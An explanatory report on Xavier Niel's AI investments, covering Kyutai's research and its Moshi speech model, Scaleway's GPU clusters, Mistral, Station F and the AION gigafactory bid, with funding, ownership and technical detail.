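# Xavier Niel's AI investments beyond Station F: Kyutai, Scaleway and Mistral AI

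## What did Xavier Niel set out to build, and where does Station F come in?

Xavier Niel is a French telecoms entrepreneur who founded Station F, a startup campus in Paris, and the iliad group, which owns the internet and mobile operator Free. He has also backed artificial intelligence through three ventures. Iliad owns Scaleway, a cloud-computing company, and co-founded Kyutai, a nonprofit research laboratory. Niel himself was an early investor in Mistral AI, which develops language models.

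Niel, who is self-taught and has been in the business since the late 1980s, co-founded France's first internet provider in 1993 and started Free in 1999, according to *Xavier Niel*, a short biography on the website of ai-PULSE, Scaleway's AI conference. By 2023 iliad also ran networks in Italy and Poland, and the iliad Group (2023) reported 47 million subscribers and €8.6 billion in yearly revenue. Niel also buys into foreign telecoms operators personally, so a headline about "Niel's money" can mean iliad's or his own, and the difference matters for the AI ventures.

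Station F occupies the Halle Freyssinet, a 1920s freight station. According to Station F's *About* page, Niel bought the building in 2013 to put 1,000 startups under one roof. The campus opened on 29 June 2017 and now hosts around thirty programmes, many run with outside companies that coach a selected group of young firms.

### Training, GPUs and open weights

A language model is a list of numbers, often billions of them, which engineers call parameters or weights. Training sets their values. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next word, and the program measures the error. It then shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

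Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and many of the calculations do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor does a few at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands, which is why a chip designed for video games became the main tool of AI. A single GPU is too slow and has too little memory for a large model, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them over a fast network to form a GPU cluster, which companies often call a supercomputer. Niel's plan centred on the H100, a GPU that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.

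Most firms that want to train a model do not want to own a cluster, so a cloud provider such as Scaleway buys the machines and rents them out over the internet. Iliad runs the buildings that house the machines, including their power supply and cooling, through a separate company, OpCore.

A developer can keep a trained model's weights, the numbers learned in training, private and sell access to the model, or it can release them so that anyone can download and run the model. A model released this way has open weights. Open weights alone don't tell an outsider how the developer made the model. At its launch, Kyutai said it intended to publish its training code and an account of the training process as well, according to The Decoder's *French AI lab Kyutai secures $330 million*.

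### The plan of September 2023

iliad announced its AI plan on 26 September 2023, in a press pack that opens with a signed message from Niel. His argument runs in steps. "To have clout in the AI market, you need computing power," he wrote; computing power takes supercomputers, and supercomputers take massive investment. He then gave a political reason, sovereignty: "in order to protect our data, we need platforms located within our borders." Finally he argued that one champion would not be enough without an ecosystem around it, and that this was why iliad was also setting up a laboratory.

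The plan had four parts. First, iliad had bought an Nvidia supercomputer with 1,016 H100s and was installing it in a data centre near Paris. The iliad Group called it the most powerful "cloud-native" AI supercomputer yet deployed in Europe, a category that excludes the large publicly funded machines that scientists use. Second, Scaleway would rent out this capacity in small or large amounts, along with its own data storage and Nvidia's software. The third part was the laboratory, which Niel chaired, with "over €100 million" already invested. The fourth was a yearly AI conference at Station F, which iliad wanted to make the leading one in Europe.

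In September the laboratory had no public name. Its stated purpose was to help build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and to make it available to everyone by publishing the results. It would also take on doctoral students. Scaleway would supply the computing power, so the laboratory depended on the first part of the plan from the start.

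Accounts of the plan usually give its cost as €200 million, but iliad's press pack gives a cost only for the laboratory. TelecomTV's *Iliad targets European AI lead with hefty investments* attributed the total to media reports, and French Tech Journal's *Xavier Niel's Plot To Win AI For France* described it as Niel's own money, spread over the supercomputer, the research centre and the conference. If both the total and the laboratory's share are right, about half went to research, and most of the rest presumably went to Nvidia.

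Niel's investment in Mistral, which had raised its first funding in June 2023, was separate from all of this.

### The launch at Station F

The first conference, named ai-PULSE, took place at Station F on 17 November 2023. Niel used it to present the laboratory, now called Kyutai (Japanese for "sphere"), alongside two co-founders on stage: Rodolphe Saadé, head of the shipping group CMA CGM, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Kyutai (2023) announced €100 million each from iliad and CMA CGM and a total of nearly €300 million. Berthelot and Patel (2023) noted in *Billionaires including Eric Schmidt plow $300 million into a non-profit* that Schmidt did not disclose his share. Niel told the audience that Scaleway would supply the lab with H100s at cost. The launch release no longer used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" and instead described large models that handle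 text, sound and images.

Talent was one of several reasons Niel gave for the venture. "We know we have the best talent in Europe and in France," he said in his keynote, as French Tech Journal quoted him. Kyutai's first hires give the boast some support. Four of the six founding researchers had spent time at Facebook AI Research, the laboratory of the American company Meta, and two had worked at Google's DeepMind. The Decoder described the freedom to publish as one of Kyutai's main arguments in recruiting.

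Another reason was concern about dependence. Niel expected AI to enter everyday life within a few years, and he wanted open models "created in Europe" to be available by then. He did not explain in the keynote what would go wrong without them. The September message had been more definite, but it dealt with where data is stored. A French data centre full of Nvidia chips addresses that concern but still leaves its users dependent on American suppliers. Scaleway (2026) has since expanded beyond France, announcing in October 2026 its first supercomputer abroad, in Sweden, with chips from Nvidia's American rival AMD.

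Niel has made conflicting statements about computing power. In September 2023 he called for massive investment in it, but seven weeks later, in the Kyutai release, he said of Europe, "We have all the computing power that's needed." Perhaps he meant that the new cluster was enough for one laboratory, which is a fair claim. His own group's later actions contradict the claim about Europe as a whole. iliad announced a €3 billion plan for AI infrastructure, and its chief executive, Thomas Reynaud, explained the spending by calling this a decisive time for society's future, as Capacity Media's *Iliad Group commits €3bn in European AI infrastructure push* reported. In May 2026 iliad and Scaleway joined a French bid for an AI gigafactory, one of the very large computing sites that the European Union plans to support. In an announcement published by EDF (2026), the partners argued that Europe's competitiveness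 would depend on access to "massive computing power" that is affordable and sovereign.

President Emmanuel Macron also addressed the conference by video. European governments and the Parliament were then negotiating the final text of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. They disagreed most over whether it should impose duties on the companies that develop general-purpose models or only on those that put a model to a risky use. Under the second approach, a bank that used a model to screen loan applicants would be responsible for the screening, while the firm that trained the model would have few obligations. Macron wanted the law to "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to AFP's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). He also promised faster public spending on computing infrastructure and asked private investors to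 contribute.

Niel agreed with him on the law, arguing that Europe was behind and that rules on developers would slow the newcomers who might still catch up. Schmidt said more bluntly that France would win "if Brussels is kept under some level of control". The argument about newcomers is worth considering, since compliance costs burden a small firm more than they do Google. But lighter rules would also have suited Niel's and Saadé's investments. As Berthelot and Patel pointed out, both men were seed investors in Mistral, and both had put money into Poolside, another young company that builds models.

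By August 2026, the head of iliad wanted France to speed up the authorisation of AI data centres, which he said takes two and a half years (Lellouche, 2026, *« Deux ans et demi pour autoriser un data center IA en France »*).

### Who owns and who pays

French Tech Journal wrote that Kyutai's first €100 million "came from Niel", but Kyutai named the iliad group as the donor in its own release. Journalists readily use the two names interchangeably because Niel founded iliad and chairs it, but his ties to the five organisations in this report differ considerably.

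Station F is the most personal of them. Its *Legal Information* lists a single, unnamed shareholder and a share capital of about €123 million. The building, its renovation and a residence for founders cost €250 million, and Ville de Paris (2020) states that Niel financed the project essentially himself. However, Barbanel's *STATION F (HALLE FREYSSINET)* (2024), a project sheet from an engineering firm that worked on the building, lists the Caisse des Dépôts, a French public investment institution, as co-financier.

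OpCore was an iliad subsidiary in 2023. In March 2025, funds managed by InfraVia, a French investment firm, bought half of it, for €430 million according to IPE Real Assets. Scaleway remained its key customer.

| | What it is | Who owns or funds it | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station F | Startup campus | A single-shareholder company; Niel is the founder | Mostly Niel's own, with co-financing from the Caisse des Dépôts |
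| Scaleway | Cloud provider | iliad | iliad's |
| OpCore | Data-centre company | iliad 50%, InfraVia funds 50% | Shared |
| Kyutai | Nonprofit research lab | Founding donors: iliad, CMA CGM, Schmidt | Shared; €100 million of it iliad's |
| Mistral AI | Model developer | Many investors, Niel among the first | Niel's own, for a share in the company |

Aude Durand, iliad's deputy chief executive, is in charge of the group's AI strategy, managed the creation of Kyutai and chairs Scaleway, according to ai-PULSE's *Aude Durand*. It is hard to establish how much the group now spends on each. When iliad presented its half-year results in August 2026, it claimed 50% growth in its cloud business but declined to give precise figures for Scaleway or Kyutai, Lellouche reported.

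Niel also invests in AI infrastructure outside iliad. His personal holding company, NJJ, agreed to take 10% of Mara France, the French arm of an American company that had bought a stake in Exaion, a subsidiary of the electricity group EDF. Niel has a seat on Exaion's board. Exaion sells secure cloud services and AI computing, a business similar to Scaleway's.

### What Station F has to do with the three

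Niel founded Station F, and his AI ventures have used it for events. Kyutai's researchers announced the lab there, but Kyutai was never a resident. It gave its base as "central Paris", and its offices are elsewhere in the city. Station F has also hosted the ai-PULSE conference repeatedly. The second edition was scheduled there for 7 November 2024. At the third, on 4 December 2025, the organisers counted more than 1,600 people, according to Scaleway's *ai-PULSE 2025*. The fourth followed on 13 October 2026.

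Besides hosting a yearly event on the campus, Scaleway has helped run a programme there for startups that build on open-source AI. Station F (2023) announced the programme in November 2023, with places for five teams. Meta led it with Scaleway and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. For the second edition, from October 2024 to February 2025, more than 150 startups from 20 countries applied for five places. Meta's researchers mentored the winners, and Scaleway gave them computing power. The third edition is about transport, and HEC Paris' *AI Startup Program* lists Meta, Hugging Face and SNCF Connect & Tech, the railway company's ticketing arm, as partners, but no longer Scaleway.

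Mistral became a Station F partner only recently, on 29 January 2026, when Station F (2026) said that Mistral's staff would run workshops on campus and hold sessions for the more advanced AI startups. Station F's 2023 announcement mentioned Mistral's record seed round as news from the wider French scene before discussing the campus's own companies, starting with Hugging Face. Nothing in it suggests that Mistral developed at Station F. *STATION F after 9 years and 9000+ startups*, an anniversary post by the campus's director (Varza, 2026), also lists Mistral's purchase of the startup Koyeb among recent acquisitions on campus.

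The campus's main AI effort in 2026 is an accelerator called F/ai. It took in 20 startups in January, by recommendation only, and aims to bring each to €1 million in revenue within six months. Station F (2026) listed 24 partners, 16 technology companies and eight investment funds. Mistral and Kima Ventures, Niel's fund for young companies, are on the list, but Scaleway and Kyutai are not. The cloud providers on it include Amazon's AWS and the French company OVHcloud, which both compete with Scaleway. In July, Station F (2026) announced six more partners, including Nebius, which also rents out GPUs. Startups in F/ai can still become Scaleway customers, but the accelerator introduces them to Scaleway's competitors first.

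## What has Kyutai done with its €300 million?

Kyutai has used its money to build a small laboratory that started by researching speech. Its best-known result is Moshi, a voice model it released in 2024. The laboratory has since moved into images, robotics and simulated environments, and two companies have grown out of it.

### The money and the people

Since iliad and CMA CGM account for €200 million of the lab's funding, Schmidt and any smaller donors must have given just under €100 million between them. At the launch, Kyutai described the whole sum as "already invested". Paquette (2026) wrote in *Kyutai, le labo IA à but non lucratif*, an article for the French business news site l'Informé, that the three founders had promised to invest €300 million by 2027. Both could be true if the donors committed the money in 2023 and are paying it in instalments, though neither account gives a schedule.

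Spread evenly over four years, €300 million comes to €75 million a year, or €2.5 million for each of thirty researchers. Salaries can't account for that much, so either most of the money goes to computing or much of it is still unspent.

Six researchers founded the lab. Patrick Pérez, who came from the car-parts maker Valeo, became chief executive. Edouard Grave had co-led the development of Meta's language model LLaMA, Hervé Jégou had been a director at Facebook AI Research, and Laurent Mazaré had worked at DeepMind and the trading firm Jane Street. Alexandre Défossez and Neil Zeghidour had each worked on neural audio codecs, models trained to compress sound. This probably explains why the lab started with voice. A scientific committee of three advised them: Yejin Choi, a specialist in language at the University of Washington; Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; and Bernhard Schölkopf,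 a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen.

The team has grown slowly. Filloux (2024), in *Kyutai, le commando français contre l’IA américaine*, found about twenty employees in one wing of a seventeenth-century mansion in the Marais. Kyutai (2025) reported "more than 20" people, including students, the following May. The figures for 2026 conflict. In a June interview with Journal du Net, *Kyutai créera plusieurs world models selon les cas d'usage* (2026), Défossez said the team had 22 people, from postdocs to interns. In September, Paquette wrote of about thirty researchers. Summer hiring or a different way of counting could explain some of the gap, but the exact number from Défossez, a co-founder, seems safer for June.

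### How Moshi works

Most voice assistants of 2024 were chains of separate programs. One detected that the user had stopped talking, a second transcribed the words, a language model wrote a reply, and a fourth program read it aloud. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) lists three faults in this design. The delays add up to several seconds. Transcription discards tone of voice and background sounds. The chain is also built for speakers who take turns, although overlapping speech makes up 10 to 20% of speaking time. The paper's alternative is a single model that continuously takes in and produces sound at the same time, which engineers call full duplex.

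A language model works with tokens, items drawn from a fixed list, so the first job is to turn sound into tokens. The codec Mimi does this. It cuts a recording into frames of 80 milliseconds, which makes 12.5 frames a second, and represents each frame by eight tokens. Each token is the number of an entry in a codebook, a table of 2,048 patterns learned in training. Picking one entry out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. The data rate is therefore:

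12.5 frames × 8 codebooks × 11 bits = 1,100 bits a second

Uncompressed 16-bit sound at the same sampling rate, 24,000 samples a second, takes 384,000 bits a second, about 350 times as much.

Seven of the eight codebooks work in sequence. The first gives a rough approximation of the sound, and each later one approximates the error that remains. The eighth works in parallel and carries mostly linguistic content, because the researchers trained it to imitate WavLM, an existing model that is good at telling speech sounds apart. They had first tried putting this content into the first codebook of a single sequence of eight, but moved it out because sound quality suffered.

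The second component is Helium, a text model with 7 billion parameters that supplies Moshi's knowledge. The team trained it from scratch on 2.1 trillion tokens of English. Helium scored 54.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects. Meta's Llama 2 scored 45.3%, and Mistral's model of similar size, which took considerably more computing power to train, scored 62.5%.

A second of spoken English takes three or four text tokens but 100 Mimi tokens, too many for a large model to generate one by one in real time. Moshi therefore uses two networks. The large one, which starts from Helium's weights, runs once per frame, and a much smaller one generates the individual tokens within that frame. For five minutes of sound, the large network runs 3,750 steps instead of 30,000.

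Moshi processes two streams of sound at once, its own voice and the user's. It learns to predict both during training, but in use the software replaces the user's predicted sound with the actual sound from the microphone. Nothing in the system marks the end of a turn. Moshi normally generates near-silence while the user talks, but it can also murmur "OK" or start speaking over the user, as people do.

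The researchers also added what they called an inner monologue. For each frame, Moshi predicts the text of its own speech before predicting the sound, so that the wording can draw on what Helium learned from text. Words arrive more slowly than frames, so padding fills about 65% of the text positions. The team found that the inner monologue was among the most important steps for the quality of the speech. The same design can also read text aloud if the text runs ahead of the sound, or transcribe speech if the sound runs ahead of the text.

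Moshi's theoretical minimum response time is 160 milliseconds, the length of two frames, because Mimi needs one complete frame before it can encode anything and the finer sound tokens run one frame behind the linguistic one. The researchers measured 200 milliseconds in practice. The average gap between speakers in human conversation, across ten languages, is 230 milliseconds.

Training such a model requires recordings with each speaker on a separate channel, which are scarce. The team began with 7 million hours of ordinary audio, then used 2,000 hours of two-channel telephone calls, and finished with more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation in which Moshi always had the same actor's voice. According to *moshika pytorch bf16*, Kyutai's technical notes for one version of the model, training ran on 1,016 H100s from Scaleway, the same number that iliad bought in 2023.

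### The safety tests

Défossez and colleagues tested Moshi for several kinds of harm, with mixed results. For toxic content they used ALERT, a set of prompts about subjects such as hate, crime and self-harm. They scored only the text of the answers, so the test missed anything that depends on tone of voice, as they acknowledged. Moshi scored 83.05 out of 100, which put it eighth of eleven, though they described it as in the middle of the table. It was well below GPT-4 (99.18) and above Mistral's early model (75.45). The score does not fully support their conclusion that Moshi showed satisfying safety "by not generating toxic content".

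Kyutai tested for memorisation by taking the 16-second clip that occurred most often in the training audio and checking how often a model reproduced it. An early version, trained on the raw data, did so in up to 0.19% of unprompted attempts, and almost every time when given the first three seconds. After Kyutai removed duplicates from the data, the rate fell to zero in 100,000 attempts, even with the prompt. This is a strong result for one very frequent clip, but it does not show how much Moshi memorised of recordings that occurred only a few times.

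A speech model might also start imitating the person it is talking to. In 100 hours of generated conversation, Moshi's voice stayed closer to its own reference than to the other speaker's in 98.7% of segments.

Kyutai's researchers tried two ways to watermark Moshi's speech, and neither worked. They first added an inaudible mark with Audioseal, an open-source tool, and the detector scored unaltered ten-second clips at 0.9999, close to certainty. After they compressed and decompressed the clips with Mimi, Kyutai's own codec, which anyone can download, the score fell to 0.08, about the same as for unmarked speech. They then tried to hide a signal in the choice of tokens, as researchers do with text, but encoding the sound again often produced different tokens, and they reported the attempt as a negative result.

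### What has overtaken Moshi

The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) called Moshi the first open-source dialogue system to take in and produce speech in real time. It has since fallen behind newer systems. In *PersonaPlex*, a 2026 Nvidia paper by Roy, Raiman and colleagues, human listeners rated the naturalness of Moshi's conversation at 3.11 out of 5, against 3.72 for Google's Gemini. Moshi's biggest weakness was interrupting. In one test, it started talking in 98.5% of cases when a speaker paused before finishing, compared with 25.5% for Gemini. Moshi replied faster than Gemini after an interruption, in about a quarter of a second, but the content of those replies scored 0.77, against Gemini's 3.38.

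PersonaPlex is a modified version of Moshi. The Nvidia team started from Moshi's weights and trained them further on 2,250 hours of synthetic conversations, which took six hours on eight GPUs. They also added a way to give the model a role and a voice, and its naturalness rating rose to 3.90. Such a large improvement from so little extra training suggests that Kyutai's architecture was sound and that its conversational training data was the weak part.

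Défossez told Journal du Net that Moshi was a research prototype that could neither reason nor use outside tools. Kyutai has since worked on some of these gaps. MoshiRAG, from April 2026, fetches facts from an outside source as the model starts its answer, before it gets to the point. In June the lab published a method for improving timing in conversation and applied it to Moshi and PersonaPlex, Nvidia's version of Moshi.

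### Translation, images and world models

Kyutai's other speech models follow from Moshi's design. Hibiki, released in February 2025, translates French speech into English while the speaker is still talking. According to Kyutai's *Papers*, its successor Hibiki-Zero can learn a new input language from less than 1,000 hours of speech. *Streaming Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Delayed Streams Modeling* (Zeghidour, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method for speech recognition and synthesis based on shifting text in time relative to audio. The larger of the two recognition models in Kyutai's *Speech-To-Text* has 2.6 billion parameters. Pocket TTS, a speech synthesiser from January 2026, has only 100 million and runs in real time on an ordinary processor, according to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*.

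MoshiVis lets a user talk with Moshi about a still picture. Invincible Voice helps people with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away speech, to hold a conversation. It went online as a demonstration in February 2026, according to Kyutai's *Blog*.

Kyutai's newest line of work is world models, which predict how an environment will change in response to actions. Developers could use them to train robots or self-driving cars. Its first large one, MIRA, simulates Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football. The team trained it on 10,000 hours of matches between bots, and it generates a four-player match at 20 frames a second on one GPU. Its quality holds for at least five minutes, the longest stretch the researchers measured.

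Kyutai has put some of its money into KE:SAI, a second nonprofit for this kind of research. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Kyutai and ELLIS Tübingen launch KE:SAI* (2026) describes a laboratory with offices in Tübingen and Paris, whose first goal is open software for self-driving cars. Kyutai provided the initial funding, but the announcement gives no amount. Schölkopf, one of Kyutai's original scientific advisers, is a co-founder of KE:SAI.

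Kyutai has released more material for some models than for others, though Défossez called it the only entirely open cutting-edge laboratory he knew of. The researchers released the code for running Hibiki and MoshiVis, and for MIRA they also released the training code and dataset. Moshi's weights are public, but its developers described their 7 million hours of audio only as "readily available audio content", which doesn't identify the recordings' sources or owners.

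### Who uses Kyutai's work

In the June interview, Défossez said that Nvidia, Alibaba's Qwen team and Mistral had built on Kyutai's models. The Nvidia claim is correct, since Roy and colleagues at Nvidia state that they started from Moshi's weights.

His claim that Qwen's speech synthesiser took up Kyutai's synthesis model needs correcting. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) credits Kyutai for its codec, Mimi. One of Qwen's two systems for turning sound into tokens builds on Mimi's way of separating linguistic content from acoustic detail, but the report's description of the synthesiser's architecture doesn't mention Kyutai's. Qwen trained its own version of the codec, which outperforms the original. Its reconstructed speech scored 0.95 for similarity to the original speaker, against 0.87 for Mimi with the same number of codebooks. A month after the interview, *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026)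 described a tokenizer that follows a different model, CosyVoice3, though it still runs at 12.5 frames a second.

Défossez's claim that Mistral's speech recogniser adopted Kyutai's method is plausible. Mistral's paper *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) reports results at several delays between sound and text, and the average error over 13 languages falls from 19.2% at 240 milliseconds to 10.5% at 2.4 seconds. An adjustable delay is also central to Kyutai's method. This similarity is consistent with Défossez's claim but doesn't by itself establish that Mistral borrowed the method.

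Mimi is probably the Kyutai release that others have adopted most widely. Kyutai's *Neural audio codecs* lists CSM, a speech model from the company Sesame, among those that adopted it. The lab's own donors have made only modest use of its work so far. Défossez mentioned a system, deployed with CMA CGM, that reads out articles from the newspaper *La Provence*. Within the iliad group, the lab works mostly with Scaleway on access to computing, and he had nothing public to report from the group's other businesses.

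### The turn towards business

In December 2025 some of Kyutai's researchers launched Gradium, a company that sells speech models, with $70 million from investors including Niel, Saadé and Schmidt. Paquette put the sum at €60 million and said it came from "the same shareholders" as Kyutai's, but Kyutai is a nonprofit and has no shareholders. Its founders donated their money, with iliad as the donor on Niel's side, whereas Gradium's investors can make a profit.

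Kyutai and Gradium also share staff. Défossez is Gradium's chief science officer and, according to his MWC Barcelona speaker biography, still supervises Kyutai projects on conversational speech, the field Gradium sells products in. Gradium has no exclusive right to Kyutai's models, which its competitors can also download, but it has some of the people who built them and a co-founder who knows what the lab will publish next.

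Kyutai opened a commercial company, Kyutai Transfer, in the summer of 2026. L'Informé first reported this on 2 September, disclosing that Niel is one of its own shareholders. Transfer's articles of association allow it to sell consulting, training and technical assistance based on the lab's research, and to create new ventures or buy stakes in them. In *Kyutai, le laboratoire d’IA de Xavier Niel, se lance dans le commercial*, Musset (2026) interpreted the move as a change in the lab's model.

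Paquette asked whether Kyutai was following OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later built a commercial company to raise capital. A Kyutai spokeswoman replied that Transfer would work like the subsidiaries of many other nonprofits, such as the Institut Curie, a French cancer research foundation, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. She said that income from partnerships would help sustain the research and that Kyutai would keep publishing all its work, including what it does with partners. Paquette objected that neither of her examples had billionaire founders or funders.

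His objection raises the question of why a laboratory with such rich backers needs to earn money. If the founders' promise runs only to 2027 and they have not renewed it, that may be part of the answer. The spokeswoman has the better argument about the structure for now, because a subsidiary that sells advice about published research has little reason to keep that research secret. OpenAI, by contrast, sells access to models whose weights it mostly withholds. The right to take stakes in other companies is the part of the statutes to watch. Kyutai's promise to publish covers its own work, but a startup partly owned by Transfer could still keep its models private.

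## How much computing power does Scaleway have, and who uses it?

Scaleway had nearly 5,000 GPUs in 2025, about five times as many as in 2023, when it installed its first AI supercomputer. It has since announced newer chips, but its releases don't include the number. Kyutai and Mistral have trained models on its machines. Iliad now wants to build on a far larger scale, with partners and some European public money.

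### What Scaleway sells

Scaleway started in 1999 as Online, a seller of web hosting and domain names, according to *The Champagne Bottle Of AI Supercomputers*, an Nvidia-sponsored feature published by The Next Platform in December 2024. Scaleway still rents out ordinary servers and storage, and it reported more than 25,000 customers in October 2023 (Scaleway, 2023).

A startup that needs computing power for AI can rent a single GPU from Scaleway for the length of a job. A company that wants to train a large model can order a cluster, which Scaleway builds to the customer's specification and rents out for one to three years. Other customers only send requests to models already running on Scaleway's machines. Scaleway added Mistral's full range of models to this service, along with Holo 2, a model from the company H that can operate a computer's interface (Scaleway, 2025).

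Scaleway widened its range further in July 2026 by buying Qarnot, a French startup that provides computing for engineering and research simulations, as ServerNews' *HPC и отопление* (2026) reported.

### Nabuchodonosor

Iliad's September 2023 plan depended on one machine, which Scaleway named Nabuchodonosor after a 15-litre champagne bottle. It consists of 127 Nvidia DGX H100 computers with eight GPUs each, or 1,016 GPUs in total. Nvidia built it to its own standard design. Yann-Guirec Manac'h, Scaleway's head of hardware research, told The Next Platform that only a few months passed between the first talks and the first training run.

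To train one model on so many chips, engineers usually give each group of GPUs a copy of the model and a different portion of the text. Each group calculates how its copy's weights should change. The groups then exchange their results over the network, average them, and apply the same change, which keeps the copies identical. This exchange happens at every training step, so a slow network would leave the chips idle much of the time.

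Nabuchodonosor has two kinds of link for this traffic. Nvidia's NVLink directly connects the eight GPUs inside each DGX. InfiniBand, the network between machines, gives every GPU its own connection of 400 gigabits a second, or 3.2 terabits a second for each machine. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, too little to train a large language model, so engineers commonly split a model across the GPUs in one machine, where the links are fastest, and use the slower InfiniBand network for the averaging.

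The network has 32 switches that connect to the GPUs and 16 more that connect those switches to one another. Each switch has 64 ports. The switches connected to the GPUs use half their ports for GPUs and half for the upper layer, so all the GPUs can send data at full speed at once, which makes this a non-blocking network. It has room for 32 × 32 = 1,024 connections. In Nvidia's design, the equipment that manages the network takes up the last eight, which is why there are 127 machines rather than 128.

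Chips fail regularly in clusters of this size, so the training program saves copies of its state at intervals, called checkpoints, and restarts from the last one after a failure. Nabuchodonosor's storage can write 1.95 terabytes a second, fast enough to save the entire contents of the GPUs' memory, about 81 terabytes, in 42 seconds.

Scaleway's *Custom-built GPU Clusters* gives the peak speed as 4,021.3 petaflops, or about four billion billion calculations a second, with each number stored in eight bits. That is 3.96 petaflops per H100, a speed Nvidia quotes for models in which half the weights are zero, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. For ordinary training the peak is half as high, about 2,000 petaflops, and real programs run well below that.

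Scaleway's energy claims are also a little too favourable. The cluster is in DC5, a data centre near Paris that draws 1.16 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers. Scaleway puts the industry average at 1.55, which implies a saving of 25%. Yet it advertises 30 to 50% on the same page, and "50% Less Power" in a heading.

### Growth since 2023

In 2024 Scaleway added more than 1,000 H100s and began to rent out clusters on demand. By December it had several clusters of 1,016 GPUs and one of 1,024, according to The Next Platform. The 1,024-GPU cluster used Nvidia's version of Ethernet instead of InfiniBand and needed 24 switches instead of 48. Scaleway had also started to buy machines from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Dell, though these still used Nvidia's chips and mostly followed Nvidia's design.

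Scaleway had nearly 5,000 GPUs in 2025, shared among its customers. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) estimates the capacity of Jupiter in Germany, Europe's most powerful public AI machine, at about 24,000 H100s. Even if every Scaleway GPU were as fast as an H100, the whole fleet would have had about a fifth of Jupiter's capacity.

At ai-PULSE in December 2025, Scaleway introduced Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra B300, an improved version of the chip generation after the H100's, and said it was the first in Europe to offer it. It also planned new cloud locations in Sweden, Italy and Germany. In October 2026, it announced a group of B300s for Copenhagen and a supercomputer in Sweden on the same day, according to Telecompaper's *Scaleway plans GPU Zone in Denmark and supercomputer in Sweden* (2026). Scaleway called the Swedish machine Europe's first AMD supercomputer for commercial AI, but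 did not give its size or start date.

The financial results are just as hard to measure because iliad doesn't publish Scaleway's revenue. In August 2026, it reported 50% growth for its cloud business, which could mean tens of millions of euros or hundreds of millions. Iliad's total revenue was €10.3 billion in 2025, so the group can fund Scaleway's investments for some time even if they lose money.

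### Kyutai, Mistral and other customers

Kyutai was to get its H100s at cost, so it brings Scaleway business but little or no profit. Kyutai says it trained Moshi on as many of these H100s as there are in all of Nabuchodonosor.

The evidence that Mistral used the cluster depends more on Scaleway's own claims. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said at ai-PULSE in November 2023 that his company was working on Scaleway's cluster and that it was "performing exceptionally well". Mensch doesn't name a model in the quotation, which Scaleway uses in its advertising. Scaleway adds that Mistral built Mixtral, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each word, on the cluster "in record time". Mistral released Mixtral a few weeks after Mensch spoke, which is consistent with Scaleway's claim but doesn't show whether Mistral had the whole cluster or did all of the training on it.

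Mistral has since begun building its own data centres, and its relationship with Scaleway has partly reversed, since Scaleway now sells access to Mistral's models.

Customers outside Niel's circle matter more for judging whether Scaleway can succeed independently of him. The best known is Airbus, which chose Scaleway in July 2026 to host some of its most sensitive applications, according to Clubic's *Le Français Scaleway a convaincu Airbus* (2026). But that contract is for secure hosting, so it is weak evidence of demand for the GPU clusters.

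### The €3 billion plan

In February 2025 iliad announced a €3 billion investment in AI infrastructure, of which €2.5 billion was to go through OpCore, the data-centre company it now co-owns with InfraVia. Most of the money is therefore for land, buildings and electricity, leaving at most €500 million for chips and everything else.

Iliad has secured two French sites for AI data centres. The main one is a former EDF power station at Montereau, south-east of Paris, with about 20 hectares of land and a grid connection of up to 700 megawatts, according to *Data centers IA* (Musset, 2026). Old power stations suit data centres because they already have heavy power lines.

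Even after iliad has secured land and power, it may have to wait two and a half years for permits before it can start building, a delay that its chief executive, Reynaud, complained about in August 2026. He has an interest in faster permits, but the delay is still a handicap. Nabuchodonosor took months to install, and Nvidia usually releases at least one new generation of chips in two and a half years.

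### The bid for a gigafactory

Iliad and Scaleway's most ambitious project is AION, a consortium that wants to build one of the EU's AI gigafactories in France. In 2025 it submitted an expression of interest for a 200-megawatt site that would cost about €10 billion. The site would have the computing power of 288,000 H100s, nearly sixty times Scaleway's fleet that year.

In May 2026 the consortium named eight partners: iliad, Scaleway, Orange, EDF, the investment firm Ardian, the supercomputer maker Bull, and the consultancies Capgemini and Artefact. The partners also named a wider group of supporters, including Kyutai, OpCore, Hugging Face and the chip designers SiPearl and VSORA. Mistral is on neither list. The announcement gave no site, cost or capacity, so the 2025 figures may be out of date. *Gigafactory IA in Europa* (Dosi, 2026) put the project at one gigawatt, five times the 2025 capacity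 figure, but the partners haven't confirmed this.

EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, opened the call for tenders for AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. It plans to choose up to seven projects in two groups. France is in the group for medium-sized sites, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Winners in this group must start with the equivalent of at least 25,000 H100s and later expand to 75,000.

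Public bodies will buy computing time for five years from the site's opening, but the consortium has to finance the buildings and machines itself. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes this as guaranteed demand. For each medium-sized site, the EU offers €100 million at first and up to €400 million for the expansion, and member states must at least match it. France has promised the first €100 million.

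If France matched the EU's maximum and paid no more, AION could count on €1 billion of public orders, a tenth of its 2025 budget, and would need private customers and investors for nearly all its money. Only €200 million of the public orders would come in the first phase, because the rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Stan (2026) described the same gap across the whole programme in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, with about €1 billion committed of the headline €30 billion.

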